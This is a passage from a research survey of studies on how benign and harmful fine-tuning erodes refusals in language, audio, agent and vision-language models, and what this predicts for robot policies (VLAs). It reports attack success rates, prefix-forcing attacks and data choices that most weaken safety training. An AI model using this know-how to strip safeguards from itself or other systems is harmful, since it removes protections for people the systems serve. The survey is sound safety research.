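A backbone's chat refusals are hard to use as the "before" measurement for a VLA. If the backbone refuses in chat and the finished policy complies, robot training may have removed the refusals, or the refusals may never have applied to controlling an arm.

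Testing the released VLA itself avoids this problem, but the VLA may fail at every task, hazardous or not, on the integrator's robot. According to Robocurve's card for its version of π0.5, VLAs do not transfer to a new robot without fine-tuning. MolmoAct2 can already control YAM arms, but it completes too few of RoboHarm's tasks for a decline to show. A tester would need hazardous tasks that the policy can complete, each with a harmless counterpart, and would learn more by scoring every stage of the attempt.

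## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments comparing language models' safety before and after fine-tuning, a comparison that the robot benchmarks lack. Most of these experiments test benign fine-tuning, in which the data has no harmful content and nobody intends to weaken the model's safety. The model usually refuses fewer harmful requests afterward, but the loss ranges from nothing measurable to most of its refusals.

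### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested two chat models with extensive safety training, Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share rated 5.

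They then fine-tuned the models on harmless public datasets, with a single pass through each. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about pictures.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
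| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The LLaVA-Instruct result is the closest to robotics. The team attached an image encoder to Llama 2 and trained the combination, which is roughly how developers make the backbone of a VLA. Learning to discuss pictures made the model give maximally harmful answers to almost one in five harmful instructions. OpenVLA could not have lost safety behavior this way, because its backbone started from base Llama 2, which had no safety training.

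Benign fine-tuning removes only part of a model's safety behavior. By comparison, when Qi and colleagues deliberately trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The losses from benign fine-tuning also varied by topic. Models consistently complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other harmful requests, so a tester who sampled only a few topics could have missed much of the damage.

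### A hundred examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a much larger loss with much less data. They fine-tuned two newer chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, with five passes through the data. The table shows the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests the model answered unsafely. It also shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%.

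| Fine-tuning | Llama, attack success | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, attack success | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Llama's MMLU scores fell by 14 points after 100 examples and almost to the level of guessing after 5,000, which is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' description of the accompanying loss of general ability as mild. A developer would probably notice general damage this severe and start again. Qwen is more troubling because it lost most of its refusals after 100 examples but less than 5 points on MMLU.

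The LoRA results matter more for an integrator. Guo and colleagues used rank 32, the rank OpenVLA's developers recommend. Neither model became less safe after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but with 5,000, Llama answered almost half of the harmful requests. Its general knowledge was nearly intact, so ordinary performance tests would have shown little sign of the problem.

Behavior cloning treats each recorded moment, rather than each whole recording, as a training example. A 20-second recording of a packing task, sampled five times a second, supplies 100 training actions, so a packing firm with 300 such recordings has 30,000. Many of these actions are nearly identical, so they can be compared only roughly with 5,000 varied text examples. Even so, 300 recordings may not be comparable to the 100-example case, and may still be enough to damage the policy's safety behavior.

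### Which harmless data does the damage

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary Alpaca data hardly affected safety. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on it, the model's responses to a set of harmful prompts averaged 1.13 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, whereas Guo and colleagues had seen the same model lose most of its refusals. The fine-tuning method probably explains much of the difference, though the teams also used different safety tests and slightly different versions of Alpaca. In a smaller LoRA run on 100 ordinary examples, Wang and colleagues measured a change in average harmfulness from 1.01 to 1.00, which fits the lack of damage in the 100-example LoRA runs above.

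Wang and colleagues suspected that harmless data damages a model's safety behavior when it teaches the model to answer requests it would at first have refused. To test this, they inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions and kept the original answers. With four keywords scattered through each instruction, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% of the instructions before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on them, it failed to refuse 69% of harmful prompts.

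When the team put the same four keywords at the end of each instruction, the model refused 94% of the instructions before training, but afterward it complied with only 5% of the harmful prompts. It had presumably learned to ignore alarming words in that position rather than become less cautious in general. Training with a single scattered keyword also did little damage, because the model had refused only a third of those instructions beforehand. Each condition had only one training run, but the gap between 69% and 5% is too large for that to matter much.

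The team then had a program rewrite whole instructions so that the model was more likely to refuse them. They made four versions of the same 100 examples, with the same answers in each. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in these versions, and its average harmfulness after training was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. An automatic content filter flagged nothing in the team's main dataset of such rewrites, so screening the data for harmful content would not have caught the problem.

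If this carries over to robots, the packing firm's recordings of hazardous goods being packed safely may weaken the policy's safety behavior the most. Suppose the downloaded policy hesitates around bleach and knives. The operator packs sealed bleach bottles and boxed knives, which is safe, but each recording trains the policy not to hesitate. A thousand recordings of shampoo being packed might weaken that hesitation less.

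The effect of fine-tuning on audio models also depends on the choice of data. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three models that answer spoken questions. Before fine-tuning, one of them, Kimi-Audio, gave harmful responses to 4.6% of harmful spoken prompts. The rate rose to 87.1% when the team took a set of harmless spoken questions and trained the model on the quarter closest in meaning to harmful prompts. Training on a random quarter of the same questions raised it only to 5.4%.

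The 87.1% rate is the most extreme result in the study. On a second set of harmful prompts, fine-tuning raised the same model's rate from 14.2% to 26.3%. Fine-tuning Kimi-Audio on random data had erratic effects. Using half of the questions lowered the rate on the original prompts to 2.9%, while using three quarters raised it to 32.7%.

The most damaging kind of similarity also differed between models. Training Qwen2.5-Omni on a quarter of the questions, chosen because they sounded like harmful recordings, did more damage than training it on a quarter chosen by meaning (23.5% against 9.4%, up from 0.2%). Audio Flamingo 3 became safer after training on questions chosen by sound. An integrator could hardly predict these effects by listening, since Roh and colleagues could not tell the selected recordings from random ones.

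The audio encoders stayed frozen during fine-tuning, so the loss of safety behavior must have arisen in the parts that process their output. The models could still detect harmful content internally but no longer refused it.

### Models trained to act

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, studied language models that operate websites or write and run code. Like robot policies, and unlike chat models, these models carry out tasks. The researchers fine-tuned them on demonstrations of harmless tasks, much as an integrator would, and tested them on both harmless and harmful tasks. The table shows results before and after fine-tuning for three open models on web tasks and two closed models on code tasks.

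| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues present this as a loss of safety, but greater skill could also explain it, as with the packing robot. On web tasks, Qwen refused more often after fine-tuning and still completed four times as many harmful tasks, while GLM almost never refused even before fine-tuning. The clear cases of lost safety behavior are Llama and Gemini, which mostly stopped refusing.

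Only the refusal column distinguishes between these explanations. The harmless tasks cannot serve as a control for skill because they were evidently much harder. Before fine-tuning, Llama completed 24% of the harmful web tasks but only 2% of the harmless ones.

As in Alt's robot experiments, text tests can be a poor guide to what a fine-tuned model does. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), several fine-tuned models got worse by similar amounts on four standard tests covering hazardous knowledge, bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but differed clearly in how harmfully they behaved as agents. One of them was trained on ToolACE, a set of ordinary examples of using software tools. None of the models lost general knowledge, as measured by MMLU.

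### A vision-language study that used harmful data

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma3-4B on 1,500 pairs of face photographs and racist answers. The model then behaved badly on unrelated questions too. This training data was harmful and very unlike a packing firm's, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning on harmless data is dangerous.

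Their testing method is still relevant. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, the fine-tuned model scored 71 on questions about pictures and 41 on questions in text alone. With the smallest LoRA matrices, the scores were 39 and 1, so a text-only test would have shown almost no problem. (The paper gives the same figure, 39.12, for another experiment, so one of the two may be a copying error, but the gap appears at every matrix size.) A tester who gives a VLA's backbone hazardous instructions in text, without an image of the scene, could miss a loss in the same way.

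### Evidence that safety training can persist

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected to find the usual loss of safety behavior but did not. He tested four open models on 144 tasks with simulated software tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests with a hidden risk, so they resemble the hazards of a packing station more than a request for malware does. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without giving the amount, and Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it.

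All four models behaved unsafely at the start, even though their developers had given them safety training. Plaut therefore had to train them to be safe before he could test whether the behavior lasted. He used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model a better and a worse attempt at the same task and makes the better one more probable. After this training, Qwen asked the user to confirm the dose. He then used DPO again to make the models more helpful, and measured how much of the improvement in safety remained:

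$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ is a model with only the safety training, $H$ is one with only the helpfulness training, and $S,H$ is one with the safety training followed by the helpfulness training. A value of 0 means the helpfulness training erased the gain, and 1 means it preserved all of it. The average was 0.84, with individual models ranging from 0.64 to 1.05.

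This is the most encouraging result for robots, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Plaut concedes that his helpfulness training may simply have been ineffective, though he doubts it. When he reversed the order, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived the safety training, as one would also expect if the helpfulness training was weak. Second, Plaut used DPO, which includes a term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, whereas integrators normally use behavior cloning, which has no such term in its loss. Plaut argues that this restraint cannot explain why the safety training persisted, since the safety training was under the same restraint and changed the models a great deal.

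Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, studied supervised fine-tuning, the text equivalent of behavior cloning. They found that much of the forgetting that others had reported came from the choice of training settings. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to do better on MMLU with commonly used settings, its score rose by 9 points, but its average on five other tests, two of them about safety, fell by 33. With a learning rate one fifth as high and smaller batches, MMLU rose by 12 points and the other tests did not fall at all. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples behind each update.)

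Developers who look only at the new task can easily choose the wrong settings. In another experiment, two versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.3% and 67.4% on tool use, but the second scored 9 points lower on older abilities. A robotics firm that chose settings by task success would pick the second. Joshi and colleagues also looked for warning signs during training, such as how far the weights had moved or how the loss changed, and found none that distinguished the bad runs.

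Even the best settings did not fully protect safety. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores for handling harmful prompts and resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Higher scores are better.

| Training | Harmful prompts | Jailbreaks | Average of nine abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 21.5 | 61.9 |
| Chemistry questions | 75.1 | 18.0 | 60.5 |
| Tool use | 73.8 | 17.6 | 59.1 |
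| Bar exam questions | 65.2 | 10.7 | 51.9 |

After the chemistry training, the average fell by only 1.4 points, but the model lost about a sixth of its already low resistance to jailbreaks. The model had more trouble learning the bar exam without forgetting. The settings that best balanced learning against forgetting on the bar exam used a higher learning rate, and with them the model lost half its resistance to jailbreaks.

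### What decides the size of the effect

Choosing less damaging data helps, but it is not enough if the training is aggressive. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples predicted to interfere least with Llama's safety training and updated all the weights. The attack success rate still rose to 53%, compared with 76% for random examples. Adding more harmless data does not necessarily increase the damage. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, picked out unusually damaging examples from Dolly and found that harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples, then declined as they added more, possibly because the later ones were less damaging.

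A higher learning rate generally does more damage to safety behavior. Qi and colleagues found this in 2023, and Guan and colleagues saw harmfulness rise to a plateau at rates above 0.00005. But no single safe limit applies to every method. Guo and colleagues used a rate four times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, and LoRA still did less damage.

Smaller batches did more damage to safety behavior in Qi and colleagues' experiments and in *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024), which trained models on selected school mathematics problems. Joshi and colleagues found no such effect at low learning rates. A likely reason for the difference is that smaller batches mean more updates for the same number of passes through the data, and the extra updates are harmless as long as each one is small.

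Stopping early may not help either. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 updates on a dataset of chat summaries, and only to 25.5% after more than 600. On database queries, the rate was 13.6% after 10 updates and 14.9% at the end. After 10 updates, an integrator's robot would hardly have begun to learn its task. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA, lost its safety behavior later, between 100 and 5,000 examples. Stopping early did help in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), where the models learned their task before they began to misbehave, but that task was writing insecure code, which is harmful data.

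Models also differ in how much safety they lose during fine-tuning, but the ranking varies between studies. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared LoRA-like methods on four model families and found that only Gemma became significantly less safe on average, while Llama was the most robust. Guo and colleagues, however, found Llama far more fragile than Qwen under LoRA. An integrator therefore cannot assume that a policy will keep its safety behavior because its backbone comes from a family that did well in one study.

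A perfect safety score before fine-tuning also does not guarantee safety afterward. Guo and colleagues gave one copy of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on 256 examples, which lowered its attack success rate from 6.2% to zero. After LoRA fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, that copy answered 24.5% of harmful requests, while the copy without the extra training answered 2.4%.

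## Why fine-tuning removes refusals, and what that predicts for robots

Harmless training data contains no examples of complying with a harmful request, so it is not obvious why training on it should weaken refusals. Researchers have offered four main explanations, all of which could be partly true. But they developed them on language models, and a robot policy may lack something that an explanation depends on.

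### Refusals that depend on the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Much of the model's safety depends on these openings. Forcing base Llama 2, which has no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Forcing the chat model to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer led it to produce harmful content in 42% of cases.

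*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety training would concentrate on the opening of an answer. If a model gives the correct next word a probability $p$, training pushes that word's score up in proportion to $1-p$. Before safety training, "cannot" might have a probability of 0.01 as the second word of an answer to a harmful request, so $1-p$ is 0.99 and the push is large. Once the model has written "I cannot help with", the rest of the refusal is fairly predictable and the push is small. The team's theorem assumes that later words are almost certain, but the probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5, so the real effect is probably milder than the theorem implies.

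Benign fine-tuning could then weaken refusals by accident. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task data usually starts directly with the answer. The first updates therefore change the opening words a lot, which may disturb refusals because they also start there. This would fit the finding that most of Llama 2's loss of safety behavior came within 10 updates.

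Two other results from the same work make this less convincing as a full explanation. Gemma-1.1-7B's rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% after training on chat summaries, while Llama 2's rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the team trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama 2's learning rate. When the team penalized Llama 2 for moving away from the original model's word probabilities, a strong penalty on the first five tokens held its rate to 3.2%, and a weak penalty spread evenly over the whole answer held it to 3.9%. The opening seems to need special protection mainly against harmful data, where the weak penalty failed almost completely. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful data cut the probability of a refusal opening from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07 across five models.

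Other kinds of safety training can also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed unsafe words at positions 20 to 100 of the answer about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learns to assess the request before answering, which spreads the effect of safety training over the whole assessment.

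### A safety loss that rises steeply

Another explanation concerns the model's weights, whatever its output looks like. Let $L_{\text{safe}}$ be the safety loss, a number that is low when the model gives refusals a high probability on harmful requests. One update on the new task moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{task}}$, and the safety loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,(g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_{\text{task}}) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{task}}^{\top} H_{\text{safe}}\, g_{\text{task}}$$

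Here $\eta$ is the step size. The gradients $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ point in the directions in which the task loss and the safety loss rise fastest. Their dot product is positive when the task update also helps safety, negative when the update hurts safety, and zero when the gradients are perpendicular. The matrix of second derivatives $H_{\text{safe}}$ describes the curvature of the safety loss, and $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number.

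Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, with

$$g_{\text{safe}}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad g_{\text{task}}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad H_{\text{safe}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix},\quad \eta=0.1$$

The gradients are perpendicular, so the first term is $-0.1\times(2\times0+0\times1)=0$. The second term is $0.005\times100=0.5$, so the safety loss still rises by 0.5. With a curvature of 1 instead of 100, it would have risen by only 0.005. Halving the step size reduces the rise from one update to 0.125, but if the task gradient keeps pointing in the same direction, two half-sized updates reach the same point and raise the safety loss by the same total of 0.5.

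A filter that checks only for conflicting gradients would miss this. *GradShield* (2026), for example, scores training examples with a version of the first term and leaves out a remainder that grows with the number of updates and the square of the step size. The formula is also consistent with the finding that Llama lost many of its refusals even when fine-tuned on examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with its safety training.

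*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from an idealized model whose safety training has brought its safety loss to a minimum, so $g_{\text{safe}}$ is zero and the first term vanishes for every task. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$ in total, the damage is about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which equals the curvature of the safety loss at that minimum.

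They found that a few directions account for most of this curvature. A random update would almost entirely miss these steep directions. With 1,000 of them among 7 billion weights, about one seven-millionth of the update's squared length would fall along them. But training updates are not random, and Springer and colleagues argue that the curvature of the task loss can bend training toward the steep directions even if it starts out perpendicular to them.

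The two-weight model can also show this. Let the safety loss be $50b^2$, which is lowest at $b=0$, and let the task gradient be $(1+2b,\ 2a)$. Both weights start at zero, so training on the task at first changes only $a$, which has no effect on safety. As $a$ moves away from zero, training starts to change $b$ too.

| Updates of size 0.1 | $a$ | $b$ | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
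| 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 4 | −0.42 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

A developer who checked after the first update would see no damage. The theorem treats training as continuous. Under that assumption, the distance along the steep directions grows with the square of training time, and the safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling a short training run would do about 16 times the damage.

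Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but this holds only if the task bends the path in this way. They did not measure the bending because it required too much computation, but they compared the weight changes from seven datasets with the steep directions. In full fine-tuning, a larger overlap generally went with more harmful answers, with one clear exception. With LoRA, they found no clear relationship. LoRA training on school mathematics did not raise Llama-3.2-3B's average harmfulness, which was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after, on a scale from 1 to 5.

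Guo and colleagues disagree about where the steepness comes from. They found that safety training flattened the safety loss by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then made it 11 times steeper in part of the last layer. If they are right, fine-tuning created some of the steepness, which did not yet exist at the first update.

### Harm that the model recognizes but no longer refuses

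Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harm, but that recognizing it no longer makes the model refuse. They compared a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra safety training before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. At each layer, they converted the model's internal state into scores for possible next words and compared the highest-scoring refusal word with the highest-scoring compliance word. Before fine-tuning, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

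*DataShield* (2026) provides evidence for the same conclusion. After benign fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable in the model's activations, but a measure of the model's tendency to comply increased.

Some of Guo and colleagues' other evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the last layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But that state almost completely determines the next word, so the copying should work wherever in the model the damage occurred. Starting the answer with an apology cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. They reason that an apology adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must have survived. But base Llama 2, which had no safety training, responded to an apologetic opening in much the same way.

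Training on just 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. One would expect this if fine-tuning had only broken a link between recognizing harm and refusing, but also if refusing were very easy to learn.

### Refusals as stock phrases

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among its answers to ordinary instructions appeared in about 1% of them. The team then trained models to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence unrelated to the prompt. Within about 100 updates, the models reproduced either sentence almost perfectly, including on harmful prompts they had not seen in training.

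The gradients for the fixed refusal and an arbitrary fixed string were also similar in size, at 59 and 54, while the gradient for safe answers written for each request was only 7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a stock refusal is an isolated pattern, far from the model's normal output, and is easy to learn and overwrite. They concede that they can't tell from the gradients alone whether the difference comes from an answer's length, relevance or familiarity.

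If this is right, refusals written for the particular request should last longer. The table shows each model's share of harmful answers after safety training on its own dataset, and again after further training on 10,000 ordinary instructions.

| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Request-specific refusals, before | Request-specific refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
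| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Request-specific refusals left all three models safer after fine-tuning, but the models had also started out safer. During fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers rose by 26 points instead of 38 for Llama, 60 instead of 63 for Mistral, and 30 instead of 26 for Qwen. The evidence that these refusals withstand fine-tuning better, rather than just making models safer beforehand, therefore comes mostly from Llama.

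### Which assumptions a robot policy meets

The table compares the released versions of OpenVLA and π0, which probably have no trained safety behavior, with a hypothetical policy whose developer has trained it to decline hazardous instructions.

| Explanation | What it assumes | OpenVLA and π0 | A policy trained to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | The model answers in words, and the opening largely settles the rest | No words | No words, but early movements may have a similar role |
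| Steep safety loss | Safety training has reached a low loss, and the task moves the weights in steep directions | Probably no safety training | Possible, but the steepness is unknown |
| Harm recognized but not refused | The model recognizes harm and has learned to refuse because of it | Some recognition, probably no learned refusal | Met if the policy declines because it recognizes the hazard |
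| Stock refusals | One response covers many hazards and differs from normal output | Probably no learned response | Met if the policy always declines with the same motion |

The explanation based on opening words applies least well to robots. OpenVLA produces its action tokens in sequence, but it begins each action from a new camera image, so a bad start does not commit it to continuing as "Sure, here is" commits a language model to complying. π0 produces 50 actions together instead of one token at a time.

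The position of a robot's arm may still play the same role as the words a language model has already written. Once the gripper is above the leaking bleach, the camera image looks much like the middle of an ordinary packing task, and in every ordinary demonstration the arm next picks up the bottle. A robot can also refuse after starting a task. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) generates demonstrations of refusal in which the arm begins the task, approaches the relevant area and then returns to a safe home position. For a policy trained on these, the vulnerable moment would be when the arm turns back.

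Returning to the home position is also the closest robot equivalent of a stock refusal phrase. If the developer uses the same retreat for knives, bleach and power sockets, the policy has to learn one response to many hazards, much as a language model learns to answer many harmful requests with "I cannot provide information". The comparison is loose because the path home depends on where the arm is, while a stock phrase is the same every time.

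The formula for the safety loss doesn't require a model that outputs text. It holds for any smooth loss, including π0's squared error on movements, and a tester could define $L_{\text{safe}}$ as the policy's error on demonstrations of declining. For OpenVLA and π0, that loss is presumably high and far from a minimum. Springer and colleagues' starting assumption then fails because $g_{\text{safe}}$ is not zero, and training on packing could raise or lower the loss. A policy trained to decline might meet the assumption, but Springer and colleagues measured steep directions only in language models.

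Whether a VLA recognizes harm depends partly on its backbone. A backbone that never learned to refuse may still have learned from ordinary text that bleach is dangerous. But *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) found that harmful intent was harder to read from the activations of two robot policies than from those of their backbones. The prompt's format may matter too. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that language models' internal signs of harm are clearest at the special markers that open the assistant's turn, and a robot's instruction may lack these markers.

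### Predictions for robots

If a policy never learned to refuse, fine-tuning should make it more dangerous only by making it more skilled. Its completion rates should rise together on hazardous instructions and equally difficult harmless ones, as Chen and colleagues observed in simulation. If a tester found that the policy avoided the hazardous version before fine-tuning but not afterward, that would be evidence against this prediction, or against the assumption that the policy had never learned to refuse. The language-model result also should not apply where a separate planner handles refusals and the integrator does not change the planner's weights.

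If a policy has learned to refuse, the damage from fine-tuning should depend on how much the task data contradicts those refusals. In Wang and colleagues' keyword experiments, harmless data did serious damage only when the model would have refused many of the training examples before fine-tuning and could not fit them using a superficial cue, such as the keywords' position.

Fine-tuning on recordings of packing sealed bleach should therefore weaken refusals more than fine-tuning on recordings of packing shampoo. If every recording has the same instruction, though, the loss could be limited to that instruction, and the policy should still refuse hazardous instructions that are worded differently. That would help the packing firm little, because its robot receives the same instruction every time, even when a bottle is leaking.

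A robotics team could test whether Wang and colleagues' conditions apply to robots by fine-tuning separate copies of one policy on shampoo, on sealed bleach with a single instruction, and on sealed bleach with many differently worded instructions. The team would then present each copy with a leaking bottle, using both familiar and new wordings. If the conditions apply, the copy trained on varied wordings should lose its caution under both, and the single-instruction copy should lose it mainly under the familiar wording. The test also needs harmless instructions in new words, because a policy trained on one sentence may simply fail at any other. OpenVLA-OFT completed none of the 560 runs in which Karne and Balaji added a reason, harmful or harmless, to a familiar instruction.

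If fine-tuning breaks only the link between recognizing a hazard and declining, a damaged policy should relearn to decline from fewer demonstrations than a policy that never learned it. Guo and colleagues' 10-example repair did not include this comparison. A team could test it by giving 10, 30 and 100 demonstrations of returning home to a policy that had lost the behavior and to an equally skilled one that never had it. If both needed the same number, the quick repair would show only that the response is easy to learn. The test should use hazards absent from the new demonstrations, since either policy could otherwise pass by learning to retreat from the specific hazards it was shown.

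## What robot training does to a model's knowledge of harm

To decline to pack a leaking bottle of bleach because it is dangerous, a policy must still carry some information about the danger. Several teams have looked for such knowledge inside VLAs and found less of it than in the backbones. They often call the change forgetting, but that word can cover three different claims.

Robot training may have erased the model's knowledge of harm, so the network's activations no longer distinguish bleach from detergent. Alternatively, the activations may still differ, but the layers that compute the movement don't use the difference. It is also possible that the right movement never depended on the hazard in any robot demonstration, so training never linked the knowledge to action.

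A finished policy can look the same under either of the last two claims, because in both cases it contains information about harm that doesn't affect how the arm moves. But it can have lost a safety behavior only if it once acted on that information.

### An ordinary task with a harmful reason

Karne and Balaji tested whether the purpose of a task changes what a robot does. They took five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on the stove, and had a language model write reasons for doing them. In one example, a cat likes to sit on the stovetop, and the speaker either wants her to learn that it isn't her spot (implied harm), mentions that the hot surface will burn her paws (stated harm), or openly wants to burn them (blunt harm). In a harmless control of similar length, the speaker wants the stove warm before cooking dinner. Every version ends with the same request to turn on the stove.

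People could usually recognize the harm, even when it was implied. Two annotators who did not know which version they were reading saw harmful intent in 82% of the implied instructions they judged, 96% of the stated ones, all of the blunt ones and 10% of the controls.

π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of control runs. With implied, stated and blunt harm, it did so in 95.4%, 96.6% and 95.4% of runs. There were 175 runs of each kind, so the largest difference from the controls is three runs.

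OpenVLA-OFT failed in every run with a reason added to the task, even a harmless one of 12 to 14 words, so the failures had nothing to do with harm. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs with the bare task and in 19 of 20 with 20 filler words added.

Neither policy responded to the harm itself. A text filter in front of the robot would not fully make up for this, because the filters Karne and Balaji tried caught mostly openly harmful instructions.

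### Looking for harm in the activations

Karne and Balaji also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to test whether harmful intent was readable inside the models. At a given layer, they averaged the activations over the words of the instruction to get a list of numbers $h$. The probe then computes a score

$$s = w\cdot h + b$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that blunt harmful instructions score high and controls score low. Karne and Balaji always tested the probe on a task they had left out of its training.

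The result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful instruction scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The probes were almost perfect on Llama 2 and Gemma, and on Prismatic and PaliGemma, the vision-language models built from them. The table shows how much AUROC fell between the vision-language model and the robot policy.

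| Backbone | Robot policy | Implied harm | Stated harm | Blunt harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | OpenVLA-OFT | −0.27 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| PaliGemma | π0.5 | −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

For stated harm, this left OpenVLA-OFT at 0.80 and π0.5 at 0.83. Both are well above guessing, so robot training had not erased everything that distinguishes the harmful instructions.

It is less clear that the probes were detecting harm. A classifier that used only word counts, not model activations, scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the same instructions. The harmful and harmless reasons evidently use different vocabulary, and a probe on Prismatic could score very well by detecting that difference.

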